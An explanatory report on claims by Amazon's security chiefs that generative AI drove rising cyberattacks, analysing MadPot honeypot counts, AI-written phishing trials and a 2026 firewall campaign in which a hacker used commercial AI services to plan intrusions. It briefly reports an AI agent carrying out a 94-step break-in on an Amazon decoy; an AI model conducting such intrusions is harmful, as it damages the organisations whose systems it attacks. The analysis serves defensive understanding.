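# Stephen Schmidt and Amazon's claims about generative AI and rising cyberattacks

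## Who at Amazon said that AI was driving up attacks?

In November 2024 CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was seeing an average of 750 million attempted attacks a day, up from about 100 million six or seven months before. When the interviewer asked whether this was a sign that hackers were using AI, he answered "Without a doubt". Amazon runs one of the largest collections of internet-connected computers in the world and, through Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing power and storage to companies and governments. Hackers therefore have good reason to attack it, and its engineers see a wide range of hackers' activity.

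The claim is easily misattributed to Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer. His title is nearly the same as that of the person who made it, though his post is more senior, and he has often spoken about AI and hacking. His remarks in 2024 were narrower, mostly about better phishing emails and what AI could do for defenders, and no known statement of his from that year gives the daily figure.

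Both men were talking about generative AI, which means AI systems that produce text, code, images or speech on request. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the most familiar kind. A hacker can use one to draft an email or write a short program, much as an office worker does.

Phishing means sending messages that impersonate someone the reader trusts, such as a bank or an employer, to get the reader to click a link, hand over a password or pay. It is the most common form of social engineering, which means getting into a system by deceiving people. A phone call in a cloned voice is also social engineering.

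A honeypot is a decoy computer that defenders put on the internet to see who tries to break into it and how. Amazon's daily threat figures come from MadPot, its worldwide network of honeypots.

### The November 2024 interview

The *Journal* put the figure of nearly a billion threats a day in the headline of its interview. Bownds (2024) reproduced the interview on his blog in *Amazing.....the AI effect*. The exchange about AI is short enough to go through answer by answer.

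When the interviewer asked how many attacks Amazon was seeing, Moses said there were billions of attempts, averaging 750 million a day, up from about 100 million. The interviewer then asked about AI, and Moses answered, "Without a doubt." He said generative AI had given some would-be attackers access to work they had never had software engineers to do. Ordinary people could now do things they couldn't do before, because they could simply ask the computer. Amazon was seeing "a good bit of that", he said, and was also seeing attackers use AI to make phishing more realistic. He added that his teams could still find errors in every phishing message, though the messages were getting cleaner.

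Moses agreed that the rise was a sign that hackers were using AI, but one can agree with that without thinking that AI caused most of the rise, or even much of it. He put no number on AI's share, described no particular attack that AI had made possible, and didn't say how Amazon could tell such an attack from any other. Half of his answer was about phishing, which reaches people through their inboxes and would not show up as a break-in attempt on a decoy server.

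Later in the same interview, Moses gave a different reason for the increase in activity. He said that over the previous eight months Amazon had begun to see state-backed hackers it had not been tracking before, including Pakistani groups, in addition to the familiar ones from China, Russia and North Korea. Governments that had stayed out of hacking, he said, had decided they had to take part because all the big players did. He added that these groups may have existed earlier without Amazon noticing them. He did not mention AI in this part of the interview, and he did not say whether AI or the new groups mattered more.

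So the *Journal*'s summary was fair in saying that Amazon's security chief attributed the shift "in part" to artificial intelligence. But the headline, which begins with "AI Effect," makes it easy to overlook that qualification.

GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers*, a roundup that retold the interview, also named Moses as the source of the figure. He told Computer Weekly that the honeypots received about three-quarters of a billion hits a day. In a December 2024 interview for CRN's *Amazon Security Chief On Stopping 2.7 Trillion EC2 Attacks*, he repeated the rise from 100 million to 750 million but described the count as "interactions" with MadPot. CRN's reporter attributed the increase both to attackers' use of technology such as generative AI and to Amazon's improved tools for detecting threats. The second cause had not come up when the *Journal* asked about AI.

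### Two men who fit the phrase "security chief"

The *Journal* credited the claim to Amazon's "security chief" in its opening sentence and named Moses three paragraphs later. Anyone who read only the first lines, or a summary based on them, would have had to work out who the security chief was, and the obvious answer was Schmidt.

Journalists had been calling Schmidt Amazon's "security chief" for years. *Amazon's security chief says he would be 'astonished'* (Jones, 2024) is a profile of him published in Fortune in April 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *Patchwork cyber laws cost the government money, Amazon security chief says* (2024), an interview with him, followed three months later. The *Journal* seems to have used the phrase for him too. A notice on the website of the research firm Forrester, *Amazon's Security Chief Keeps Focus On Recruiting And Retaining Talent*, preserves the headline of an earlier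 *Journal* article, and Becker's Hospital Review summarised what looks like the same article as a piece about Schmidt's efforts to hire during a company-wide freeze. CRN, however, used the title for Moses in its December headline. Both uses are reasonable, since each man is in some sense in charge of security across Amazon. The loose phrase is a likely source of the mix-up, though nobody has shown that it caused it.

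The two men's similar careers make them easy to confuse. Both worked with the FBI, both spent well over a decade at Amazon, and one succeeded the other in the same job.

Schmidt worked on Russian and Chinese counterintelligence at the FBI, as he told GeekWire, and became a senior executive there. According to his speaker's biography, HumanX's *Steve Schmidt*, he was chief information security officer of AWS from 2010 to 2022 and then became chief security officer of all of Amazon. Moses investigated computer crime for the Air Force. In 1997 he volunteered for a 45-day assignment at FBI headquarters that lasted four years, as he told IT Brew (2025). The case was Moonlight Maze, an espionage campaign against the United States. He joined AWS in 2007 and became Schmidt's deputy. He took over Schmidt's AWS post in February 2022, according to AWS's profile of him, and became chief information security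 officer of all of Amazon in October 2023, according to Technology Magazine (2024).

Even the trade press has confused the two men's roles. When Schmidt was promoted in 2022, CRN's *AWS Gets New CISO As Stephen Schmidt Takes Amazon.com Role* described his new job as chief information security officer of Amazon.com, a title Moses took the following year. In its December 2024 interview, CRN wrote that Moses had been the head of AWS security for 15 years before 2023. Moses had held that post for less than two years, and Schmidt had held it for most of the time before that.

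The job titles differ by one word, "information", and Schmidt has explained why his lacks it. In AWS's *Right-Sizing Security Across Amazon Businesses* (2025), the transcript of a conversation with an AWS colleague, he said that companies had become better at protecting their computers, so some adversaries had gone back to using human spies. He said Amazon therefore needed one person to look after both buildings and data. As an example, he said that an intruder in an office lobby is a minor matter, but an intruder in a closet full of network switches is a problem for the information-security staff as well as the guards.

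Schmidt oversees physical security, information security and the security heads of the separate businesses, and he reports to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Moses works on computer security, leading security engineering and operations across the company. He continued to report to Schmidt after taking the AWS job in 2022. Moses spoke to the *Journal* as a senior Amazon official on his own subject, so it is fair to attribute his statement to Amazon, but not to Schmidt.

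### What Schmidt said about AI in 2024

Schmidt's first statement that year, in the April interview with Jones, was mainly about jobs. He did not expect security workers to lose theirs to AI, because the industry already had far more openings than people to fill them. On the contest between attackers and defenders, he said only that it was "always a race". Jones also wrote in the article that language models help write more persuasive phishing emails and that criminals clone a relative's voice to ask for money over the phone, but she did not attribute either claim to Schmidt.

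He was more definite about which defenders would benefit. He thought AI would help organisations without a security team like his the most. This is the reasoning Moses used in November, applied to defenders. A tool that supplies missing expertise is useful to a small company with no security engineers as well as to a criminal with no programmers. Neither man offered a way to tell which effect would be larger.

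In June, during the week of AWS's annual security conference, re:Inforce, Schmidt gave GeekWire his clearest account of how generative AI was helping attackers. He said it "very definitely" made them more effective "in some areas", and the area he named was writing phishing emails and other messages that try to get people to click on links. He then spent longer discussing its use in defence. He said AI could take over routine work from his engineers and leave them the ambiguous cases, where someone has to notice that a few small details do not fit together. He also said it was good at turning complicated technical evidence into a plain account that a finance chief could follow, which he counted among the hardest tasks in the profession.

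This matches what Moses would say about phishing in November. It does not say that attacks had increased in number, and it omits Moses's other point, that AI was letting people without engineers do an engineer's work.

Schmidt came closest to a claim about volume that year in his remarks at the conference, as reported in Mexico Business News' *GenAI Automates Phishing, Strengthens Cybersecurity Defenses* (2024). By that account, he said that generative AI let attackers automate their methods as well as improve them, again using phishing as the example, and he gave equal weight to AI's use in spotting intrusions. The passage on automation is the reporter's paraphrase and gives no figure, though one could infer a rise in attacks from it, since automation would normally mean more of them. Pluralsight's *AWS re:Inforce* (2024) summarizes the conference's main presentation, where Schmidt instead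 advised companies on using generative AI safely. He told them to set rules for confidential data and to keep reviewing AI applications after launch, because a model's answers change as people use it.

The daily count came up in front of Schmidt on a panel at re:Invent, AWS's main annual conference. The transcript appeared as AWS's *Adapting Security Practices to the New Threat Landscape* (2025). Chris Betz, by then the chief information security officer of AWS, said the honeypots alone had more than 100 million interactions a day. That is consistent with a count of 750 million, though it would be an oddly low way to describe one. Schmidt then said that attackers find a new honeypot in less than 90 seconds and try to break into it in less than three minutes. He argued that defenders must therefore act on fresh information, and automatically. Neither man tied these numbers to AI. When Schmidt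 brought up AI on the panel, he urged companies to find out which of their own teams were building with it.

There is no known statement from 2024 in which Schmidt gave the daily volume, whether 100 million or 750 million, or blamed AI for its growth. One may exist, because he spoke in public often that year, and his interview with Nextgov/FCW covered threat intelligence, the topic on which Amazon's executives usually mention such numbers. But Moses gave the interview that made the 750 million figure known, and he repeated the figure in later interviews.

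Schmidt later gave a daily figure of his own, which may have helped link his name to the earlier one. In Runtime's interview *Amazon CSO Steve Schmidt*, he said that MadPot was observing about a billion potential threat interactions a day. He also warned against overstating AI's role in attacks.

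## What do the daily figures count, and did AI cause the rise?

The daily figures count contacts with Amazon's decoys, and most of those contacts are probably scans, in which a program tries many internet addresses to find out which machines answer and what software they run. AI may have added to the scanning, but Amazon has not published the numbers needed to tell by how much, and its other measurements from around the same time show no comparable surge.

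### How MadPot counts

AWS described the process when it made MadPot public in September 2023. Amazon sets up a decoy at an address inside its cloud. The decoy imitates real software, such as a web server or database, but has no users and nobody advertises its address, so hardly anyone has an ordinary reason to contact it. By autumn 2024, according to AWS, MadPot was receiving traffic on tens of thousands of addresses and imitating hundreds of different services.

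A scanner then connects and might request the version number of a program the machine is running. The decoy responds as the real program would, and MadPot records the exchange. That contact already counts in the daily total as a threat interaction, a term that covers anything from a single probe to a full break-in attempt.

Many scanners go no further. Others return with an exploit attempt, in which they try to use a specific software flaw to get into the machine. The decoy responds as a real target would. MadPot collects the code the intruder sends, runs any captured malware in a sealed-off environment, and matches the behaviour against known flaws. If Amazon is confident enough in its findings, it can block the source from Amazon's network or warn the company hosting it.

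In 2023 MadPot's decoys recorded more than 100 million interactions a day, of which AWS could class about 500,000, or 0.5%, as malicious. Some of the rest were malicious too. In August 2021, for example, the decoys had recorded a request from Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, that looked harmless until Amazon's analysts used a distinctive signature to find it. But the raw total presumably also includes scans by security companies and university researchers.

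AWS has not said where one interaction ends and the next begins, so a scanner that asks one decoy for a hundred different files might count as one interaction or a hundred. The activity is mostly hackers compiling lists of possible targets, since a later AWS post places the 750 million daily interactions under that first step of an attack.

This activity hits decoys that Amazon builds for people to break into, not the systems that run its shop or hold its customers' data. An intruder who succeeds gets nothing of value. Most visitors probably aren't targeting Amazon in particular. Schmidt told Runtime that most break-in attempts on the decoys are automated, and that the high-volume criminals want any machine they can take over, for instance to generate cryptocurrency.

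### The figures since 2023

The term for what the daily figures count has changed almost as often as the figures themselves. The latest figure, from research that AWS published in December 2026, is nearly 2 billion threat interactions a day (Sugue, 2026, *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target*).

| Date | Daily figure | Who gave it | What they called it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | More than 100 million | AWS | Potential threat interactions and probes |
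| August 2024 | More than 100 million | Moses, writing for AWS | Potential threats |
| November 2024 | 750 million | Moses, to the *Wall Street Journal* | Attempts |
| Undated, probably 2025 | About 1 billion | Schmidt, to Runtime | Potential threat interactions |
| December 2026 | Nearly 2 billion | AWS, as reported by Sugue | Threat interactions |

The Runtime interview is undated, but 2025 is the most likely year. Schmidt mentions Q Developer, a coding assistant that Amazon launched in 2024, and his figure falls between those of November 2024 and December 2026.

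It is also hard to say when the big rise began. Moses told the *Journal* that the count was still 100 million in April or May 2024. His August 2024 post gave the same figure, along with the same 500,000 malicious interactions that AWS had reported eleven months before. If the August figure was current, the count rose more than sevenfold in about three months. More likely, Moses was reusing an old number, in which case the rise could have taken more than a year.

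The number of malicious interactions may not have grown as fast as the total. If they had still made up 0.5% of the total in late 2024, there would have been 3.75 million a day. CRN put the number at "hundreds of thousands" a day in December 2024, which would be less than twice the 2023 figure. But CRN's sentence closely follows the wording of AWS's 2023 post, so CRN may have loosely updated that post rather than reported a new count.

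### What the press made of 750 million

Coverage in 2023 was careful, with SecurityWeek quoting AWS's phrase "potentially harmful activity". A year later GZERO Media described the interactions as "attempted cyberattacks a day on its systems" and said that Moses had attributed the rise to generative AI "without a doubt". In the *Journal*, he had agreed only that the rise was a sign of hackers using AI. In a blog post recommending the kind of security it sells, the security company AccuKnox wrote of 750 million "daily cyberattack attempts" and listed generative AI first among the causes.

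Moses himself helped make the 750 million sound like a count of attacks. He first described it to CRN as interactions with decoys, but later in the same interview he spoke of attempts "on our systems", said Amazon saw 750 million of them a day, and credited the company's investments in security with keeping the hackers out. A reader could easily conclude that Amazon had fought off 750 million attacks in a day.

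Computer Weekly's *How AWS is protecting customers from cyber threats* reported the same volume without attributing it to AI or offering any other explanation.

### More hacking or more decoys?

CRN credited the rise partly to AWS's better tools for seeing threats, and that cause could account for a great deal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 10,000 decoys and each records 10,000 contacts a day, for a total of 100 million. If the company adds 20,000 more decoys of the same kind, the total rises to 300 million. The company then changes all the decoys, which had imitated only a web server, to imitate a database as well. A scanner looking for databases previously got no answer and moved on, but now it requests the version number and tries a few passwords. If that raises the contacts per decoy to 25,000, the total reaches 750 million, even though the hackers are running exactly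 the same programs as before.

Something like this did happen at Amazon, though nobody outside the company knows on what scale. Moses's August 2024 post says Amazon had upgraded its decoys earlier that year to detect attacks on Ivanti's remote-access software. By mid-2025, AWS had added "hundreds of new detections and MadPot service emulations". A new detection only labels traffic the decoy was already receiving, but a new emulation can attract traffic that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

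The number of decoys would help settle the matter, but Amazon gives it only roughly. Vumetric's *AWS stirs the MadPot* (2023) put it at "tens of thousands" of sensors, and AWS's description in December 2026 was the same. A network could grow from 20,000 decoys to 90,000 and still fit that description, and this growth alone would multiply the daily count four and a half times. Amazon has published no count per decoy. The best test would be to follow a fixed set of decoys, with unchanged software, through 2024.

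The total also depends on where the decoys are placed. Amazon's Sonaris system detects and blocks malicious scanning across its cloud network. To measure how well it works, AWS runs one group of decoys behind Sonaris and another without it. In September 2024 the protected group saw 83% fewer attempts at abuse, so an unprotected decoy received about six times as many as a protected one. Moving decoys from one group to the other would change the total even if the hackers did nothing different.

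AI could plausibly have played some part. A language model can write a scanning program for someone who can't program, and Schmidt conceded in the Runtime interview that some attacks might be simpler to launch "and therefore more numerous". But scanning was easy and automatic long before chatbots. One person can write a scanner once and leave it running on rented machines for years, so the number of probes depends more on the machines than on how many people can program.

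The timing doesn't fit the AI explanation very well either. The count grew about 7.5-fold in the fourteen months to November 2024, then less than threefold in the following two years, when AI systems became far better at programming and hacking. If AI were the main cause, we would expect the steeper rise to have come later.

### Amazon's other counts

Sonaris figures cover the same period but count probes aimed at customers' machines. According to an Amazon interview with Chris Betz of AWS, Sonaris blocked nearly 2.6 trillion attempts to find vulnerable services on rented servers between May 2023 and April 2024. In autumn 2024, AWS put the figure for the previous twelve months at nearly 2.7 trillion. Blocked attempts to find storage that customers had left open by mistake rose from over 24 billion to over 27 billion.

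The two years overlap by about seven months, which hides some of the change. But if the whole difference of 0.1 trillion arose in the five or so months that only the later year includes (roughly May to September 2024), probing in those months was about a tenth higher than in the months they replaced. By Moses's account to the *Journal*, the MadPot count was rising from 100 million to 750 million during that time. A sevenfold rise in scanning across Amazon's network should have produced a larger difference.

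The Sonaris count may have risen later. Cybersecurity News wrote in 2025 that AWS had blocked 2.4 trillion scanning requests in six months, nearly twice the earlier rate. The article gives little detail, and its "scanning requests" may cover more than the earlier figures did.

By contrast, AWS reported in mid-2025 that exploit attempts across its network had fallen by more than 55% in twelve months, even though it had expanded what it could detect. Amazon thought its own blocking had helped, but said many of the factors were outside its control. A hacker whose scanner meets a blocked connection may never send the exploit, so the fall doesn't prove that hackers were trying less hard. It is still some evidence against the view that AI was causing a huge number of new attacks across the internet that year.

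These three series aren't directly comparable. MadPot records contacts with decoy machines that Amazon keeps redesigning. Sonaris counts only the probes it recognises and blocks, so better rules can raise its total, while blocking a persistent scanner early can lower it. Exploit attempts are a later and more serious step than scanning, and one can rise while the other falls.

None of the daily figures include phishing, because a decoy server has no inbox and no employee to fool. Runtime's interviewer asked Schmidt whether generative AI was behind the speed and number of automated attacks. He answered that hackers were using AI mostly for phishing and other social engineering, and tended not to use it for automated exploitation. He also said that Amazon had seen "the same kind of level of scanning many years ago", and that what had changed was how soon a break-in attempt followed. If AI's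 main effect was on phishing, MadPot's counts would not show it.

### Measurements from outside Amazon

No outside researcher seems to have tested Amazon's explanation directly, which would be difficult without knowing how many decoys Amazon used. Data from smaller honeypots still help in interpreting the figures.

APNIC's *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026) describes a decoy at the University of Dhaka, part of a network run by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific region's registry of internet addresses. The decoy recorded more than 63,000 attacks from 4,262 addresses in 12 days, or about 5,250 a day. Twenty thousand decoys with the same traffic would record about 105 million a day, which is close to Amazon's figure for 2023. The two organisations may count attacks differently, but a large network can record a nine-figure total from the internet's ordinary background attacks alone.

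A honeypot's count can also jump because a handful of machines send the same requests over and over. SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield Honeypot Log Volume Increase* examines a dramatic rise in traffic to several honeypots in mid-2025. One of them produced nearly 58 gigabytes of web logs in a day, against an earlier record of about 35. The busiest two blocks of addresses sent almost 36 billion requests, around half of the total from all the networks listed, and only eight addresses in those blocks were active. Nearly all the requests in the listing were for either a site's front page or a settings page that scanners were checking on SonicWall security devices. When the researcher, Jesse La Grew, removed every network that had sent more than a million requests in a day, an obvious increase remained, so the heavy senders explain only part of the rise. This happened after Amazon's jump and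 can't explain it.

It is just as hard to tell from such a total how many visitors there were. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a single operator whose script used 43 to 473 forged browser and crawler identities per run to make its requests look like they came from many visitors. The researcher had stopped using decoys merely to collect background noise, calling it "increasingly of little value".

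### Are hackers finding new machines faster?

The speed figures have changed less than they seem to. In 2023, AWS said that scanners found a new decoy in about 90 seconds and that break-in attempts began three minutes later on average. It attributed this to heavy scanning and extensive automation, and did not mention AI. Moses gave Computer Weekly nearly the same times at the end of 2024, and Schmidt repeated them to Runtime.

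In *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up*, Knight (2026) quotes Schmidt as saying in December 2026 that an adversary had taken only 87 seconds to trip one of Amazon's sensors, and that this "used to be hours at least". The figure from 2023 was 90 seconds.

The comparison probably comes from AWS's new research on decoys that imitate AI software. According to Sugue, the median time before an exploit aimed at AI software reached a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The 87 seconds was the fastest first contact of the year. Schmidt appears to have compared the fastest case in 2026 with a typical case from 2024, which makes the change look about 800-fold. The median time fell about elevenfold. He may instead have been thinking of an earlier period, since he had told Runtime that hackers once took a day or two to follow up a scan.

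An elevenfold change in two years is still large, and defenders of AI software have much less time than before. But hackers had less reason to look for such software in 2024, when fewer organisations ran it. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, only appeared that November, and servers that use it are now among the targets. Hackers would have begun to check for these servers sooner as they became common, even without AI.

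### The 2026 rise in exploit attempts

The same research found that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software grew by about 800% during 2026, from some 680,000 between January and March to 6.2 million between July and September. Attempts against everything else that MadPot tracks rose by about 80%. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) names Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, as the research's author.

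The 800% rise is in attempts to attack AI software, and it doesn't show whether hackers used AI to make them. Nearly half of the AI-targeted exploits seen in 2026 aimed at flaws that first became public that year, so hackers had many new flaws to try. The rise also started from a small base. Even in the third quarter, there were about 67,000 attempts a day against AI software, on a network that records nearly 2 billion interactions.

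The 80% rise is more relevant to Moses's claim, because it covers ordinary targets and comes from a time when AI could do much more for a hacker than in 2024. It is steep for half a year, and it is based on exploit attempts, which are better evidence of hostile intent than raw contacts. AI may well be part of the reason, but the published findings don't give attempts per decoy or separate the attempts that involved AI from those that didn't. AWS did catch what it believes was an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, breaking into one of its decoys. The agent took 94 actions, too few to visibly change the daily count.

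## Does AI make unskilled attackers and phishing more dangerous?

AI makes phishing more dangerous, mainly because attackers can write a different message for every target with little effort. The evidence that it makes unskilled hackers more dangerous is weaker. In the best-documented case, AI helped someone of modest ability break into hundreds of organisations' equipment, but only where the defences were poor.

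Schmidt said AI makes both unskilled attackers and phishing more dangerous in an interview with Runtime, published in its June 2025 newsletter *Why AI agents aren't attacking your database (yet)*. He said AI was "lowering the barrier to entry" because people could now generate malicious code that once took real programming knowledge to write. He also said phishing emails a few years earlier had been "so obviously bogus" that people could easily discard them, but ordinary people now found it harder to tell what was real.

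In The Record's *Amazon’s Schmidt talks China, cyber traps and the battle in the cloud*, Schmidt said AI removes the spelling errors, bad grammar and poor formatting that give phishing messages away, which makes people much more likely to click. But he told Runtime that AI was an "accelerant to existing techniques". He said it changes how people create code but not how the code works, so Amazon's basic ways of detecting attacks still applied.

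The two claims conflate three possible effects: more people attacking, the same people attacking more, and each attempt working more often. These are hard to tell apart by counting victims. If 100 gangs each send 1,000 phishing emails a day and one email in 1,000 works, there are 100 victims a day. The number doubles if another 100 gangs start up, if each gang sends twice as many emails, or if two emails in 1,000 work.

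A researcher could test whether AI creates new attackers by giving it to half of a group of beginners and comparing how many in each half break into a practice system. Another test could check whether AI lets existing attackers do more by comparing a gang's output, or its cost per attempt, before and after it started using AI. The success rate of phishing is the easiest to test, since researchers can randomly assign people to receive AI-written or human-written messages and count the clicks.

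### Do people click more on AI-written phishing?

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested phishing emails on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For 3,310 of them, a program searched the web for the person's email address, used AI to write a short profile from the results, and composed an email to match, such as a conference invitation. Such tailored messages are called spear phishing. For another 100 employees, a senior researcher researched and wrote the emails by hand, with five minutes to read and two to write for each. The rest got a generic email, either an AI-written survey invitation or a human-written password notice.

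The AI's tailored emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with 3.7% for its generic email and 4.1% for the human-written generic one. The researcher's tailored emails had the highest click rate, 24.2%, but there were so few of them that the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 33%.

The benefit of tailoring is probably smaller than the "almost triple" in the paper's abstract. Only people with information about them online got tailored emails, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who had information online. About 7% clicked on the AI-written version and 5% on the human-written one. In this fairer comparison, the click rate for tailored emails was about one and a half times that of the generic AI emails and twice that of the human-written ones. These groups were small, so the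 ratios are rough.

The comparison between the two generic emails comes closest to testing Schmidt's point about spelling and grammar, and AI had no advantage in it. But the human-written email was a competent template from the university's training programme, and the two emails were about different things. None of these trials tests the case Schmidt described, in which a scammer who writes badly starts using AI. He does seem to be right about the text itself, since *SoK* (2025), a review of the research, reports that AI-written phishing can have fewer obvious spelling and grammar errors.

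A much smaller trial found much higher click rates. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% when a person helped the AI. With about 25 people in a group, one person's click moves the rate by four points, so the trial can't establish that AI and experts are equally good. The 2026 paper also describes an older trial, first reported in a December 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

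The earlier experiments that Czybik and colleagues review are just as mixed. In one, with 112 participants, AI-written emails had a click rate of 44%, compared with 79% for emails that people had built around psychological tricks. In another, at a university with more than 9,000 people, AI-written emails were as effective as human-written ones.

The 10% rate is probably lower than what a criminal could get today. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used small AI models they could run on their own hardware. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few volunteers. The researchers also had the university's spam filter let their emails through, which would tend to raise the rate but may not have raised it by much, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when it did check them.

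Tailoring can also backfire. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had an AI model write phishing emails for 180 American workers, who knew the emails were fake and said what they would do with each. When an email mentioned only the person's workplace, they said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. When the model also had the person's name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project, the figure was 43.0%. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, and so did a request that would normally have come by phone or office chat. Participants cited a message's style slightly more often as a reason to doubt it than as a reason to believe it. Because they reported only what they would do, the percentages aren't comparable with real click rates.

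AI's clearest advantage is cost. The researcher at the German university needed nearly twelve hours to write 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. The program wrote 4,010 in about 50 hours of computing, for roughly $120, and the 3,310 sent got 330 clicks. A skilled person still wrote better emails, but a criminal who wants as many victims as possible would choose the program. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

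### Have losses risen to match?

Public statistics don't show whether AI has made phishing more dangerous. Francia and colleagues note that phishing and related impersonation make up the largest share of complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre, and that an industry group counted just over a million phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025. But some reports count complaints and others count confirmed breaches, and they concluded that these figures can't reliably show whether phishing is becoming more targeted. The totals also don't separate AI-written messages from the rest. The trials don't settle the question either, because they measure clicks, and people who click don't necessarily give up a password or lose money.

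There is some reason to expect a large effect. Czybik and colleagues cite figures from the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of breaches. If these are even roughly right, AI could do far more harm by making tailored messages easy to produce than by cleaning up generic ones.

But unskilled criminals have had other ways to phish besides using AI. In March 2026, on the FBI's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast, two of the bureau's cyber officials discussed Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service that police and technology companies had just shut down. For $120, a customer could rent it for ten days and get fake login pages that captured passwords and one-time login codes. It had run since 2023 and by mid-2025 accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. The service handled the technical work whether or not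 AI wrote the emails, so services like it could have contributed as much as better-written emails to any rise in successful phishing over those years.

### The firewall campaign of early 2026

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking hacker, or possibly a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. FortiGate is a widely used make of firewall, a device that controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Moses published the details in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026).

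Amazon saw no sign that the hacker had used a flaw in the firewalls. The owners had left the login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second step such as a code or a security key. The hacker used at least two commercial AI services to write software, plan attacks and produce reports. The hacker once gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to get further in. At several organisations, the hacker stole complete databases of login details. The hacker also targeted backup systems, which can be a step towards ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

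Amazon rated the hacker's own skill as low to medium. The hacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine jobs, but when an attack failed, could not work out why or find another way in. The hacker's notes record repeated failures against organisations that had installed their updates or closed off services they didn't need. One note described a victim's main systems as "well-protected". In such cases the hacker generally gave up and tried another target.

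Amazon knows so much because the hacker left plans, tools and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. A more careful hacker could have used AI in the same way without anyone finding the files, so the case may make hackers who use AI look clumsier than they usually are.

The campaign is good evidence that AI lets an existing attacker do more, because Amazon judged that so much custom software would normally indicate a well-resourced development team. It is weaker evidence that AI creates new attackers, because nobody knows what this person could have done without it, and password guessing and scanning are both older than chatbots. We can infer little from it about success rates, since Amazon didn't say how many firewalls the hacker tried.

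Amy Herzog of AWS explained on the FBI podcast that a hacker won't bother with a target that isn't worth much if attacking it takes effort. AI reduces that effort, so the hacker may as well try everyone. That is bad news for small businesses that had assumed they were too unimportant to attack. But basic precautions still work against this kind of hacker, who has no reason to spend time on a difficult target when the next may be easy.

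Jason Bilnoski, who heads the FBI's cyber operations, took much the same view on the podcast. He said AI was not inventing new types of attack but was "dramatically increasing" the speed, scale and accessibility of existing ones. Greater accessibility is the same thing as the lower barrier to entry Schmidt described. Bilnoski gave no figures for it, such as how many suspects had no technical background. He also said that most of the attacks the bureau sees still exploit weak login protection, which was also the problem with the firewalls.

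### Can beginners hack with AI's help?

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial in which beginners try to break into computers with and without AI, which would be stronger evidence than any single case. The closest studies use capture-the-flag contests, in which people attack practice systems to find a hidden piece of text.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice through such exercises and reported that AI made it easier to get started, but one learner's experience can't show how beginners in general would do. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) surveyed 41 contestants before and after a contest. Many teams had planned to work alongside the AI but handed it whole tasks under time pressure. They ran into flawed reasoning, made-up facts and code that didn't work, and trust fell most among the contestants who knew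 the most. A beginner would have had more trouble spotting those mistakes. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), another study of a contest, says it is "unclear to what extent" AI help improves performance on security tasks.

The evidence is more encouraging for defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), non-experts got significantly better at spotting intrusions in network data when they worked with a language model. This supports the argument by Schmidt and Moses that AI can make up for some missing expertise, but the study tested recognising attacks, which is a different skill from carrying them out.

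Amazon has tested one of its own models for this danger. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, found that the model answered more security questions correctly than its predecessor but solved no more of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Some of the failures happened because safety filters stopped the model before it finished, not necessarily because it lacked the ability. Amazon's own security teams did the hands-on testing, so it doesn't show what a beginner could have done with the model. AI systems have also become much better at hacking since mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of what beginners can do now.

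### Fake job applicants

Schmidt has also spoken in detail about North Koreans who get remote technology jobs under other people's names and pass their wages to the regime. In a LinkedIn post that ITPro quoted in December 2025, he said Amazon had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024 and was detecting 27% more such applications each quarter.

Schmidt did not blame AI for the rise when he discussed it with Kell (2025) in *How Amazon's CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers*. AI came up because the applicants wanted well-paid AI jobs and because Amazon used AI models to screen them. The change in method he described was from inventing people to buying the identities of real Americans. Some of the 27% rise may reflect better screening, which Amazon had been refining for two years.

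One worker did get in through a contractor. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that Amazon became suspicious because the worker's keystrokes took more than 110 milliseconds to reach Seattle, rather than the few tens of milliseconds expected from someone in the United States. Schmidt said Amazon would have missed the worker if it hadn't been looking for North Koreans.

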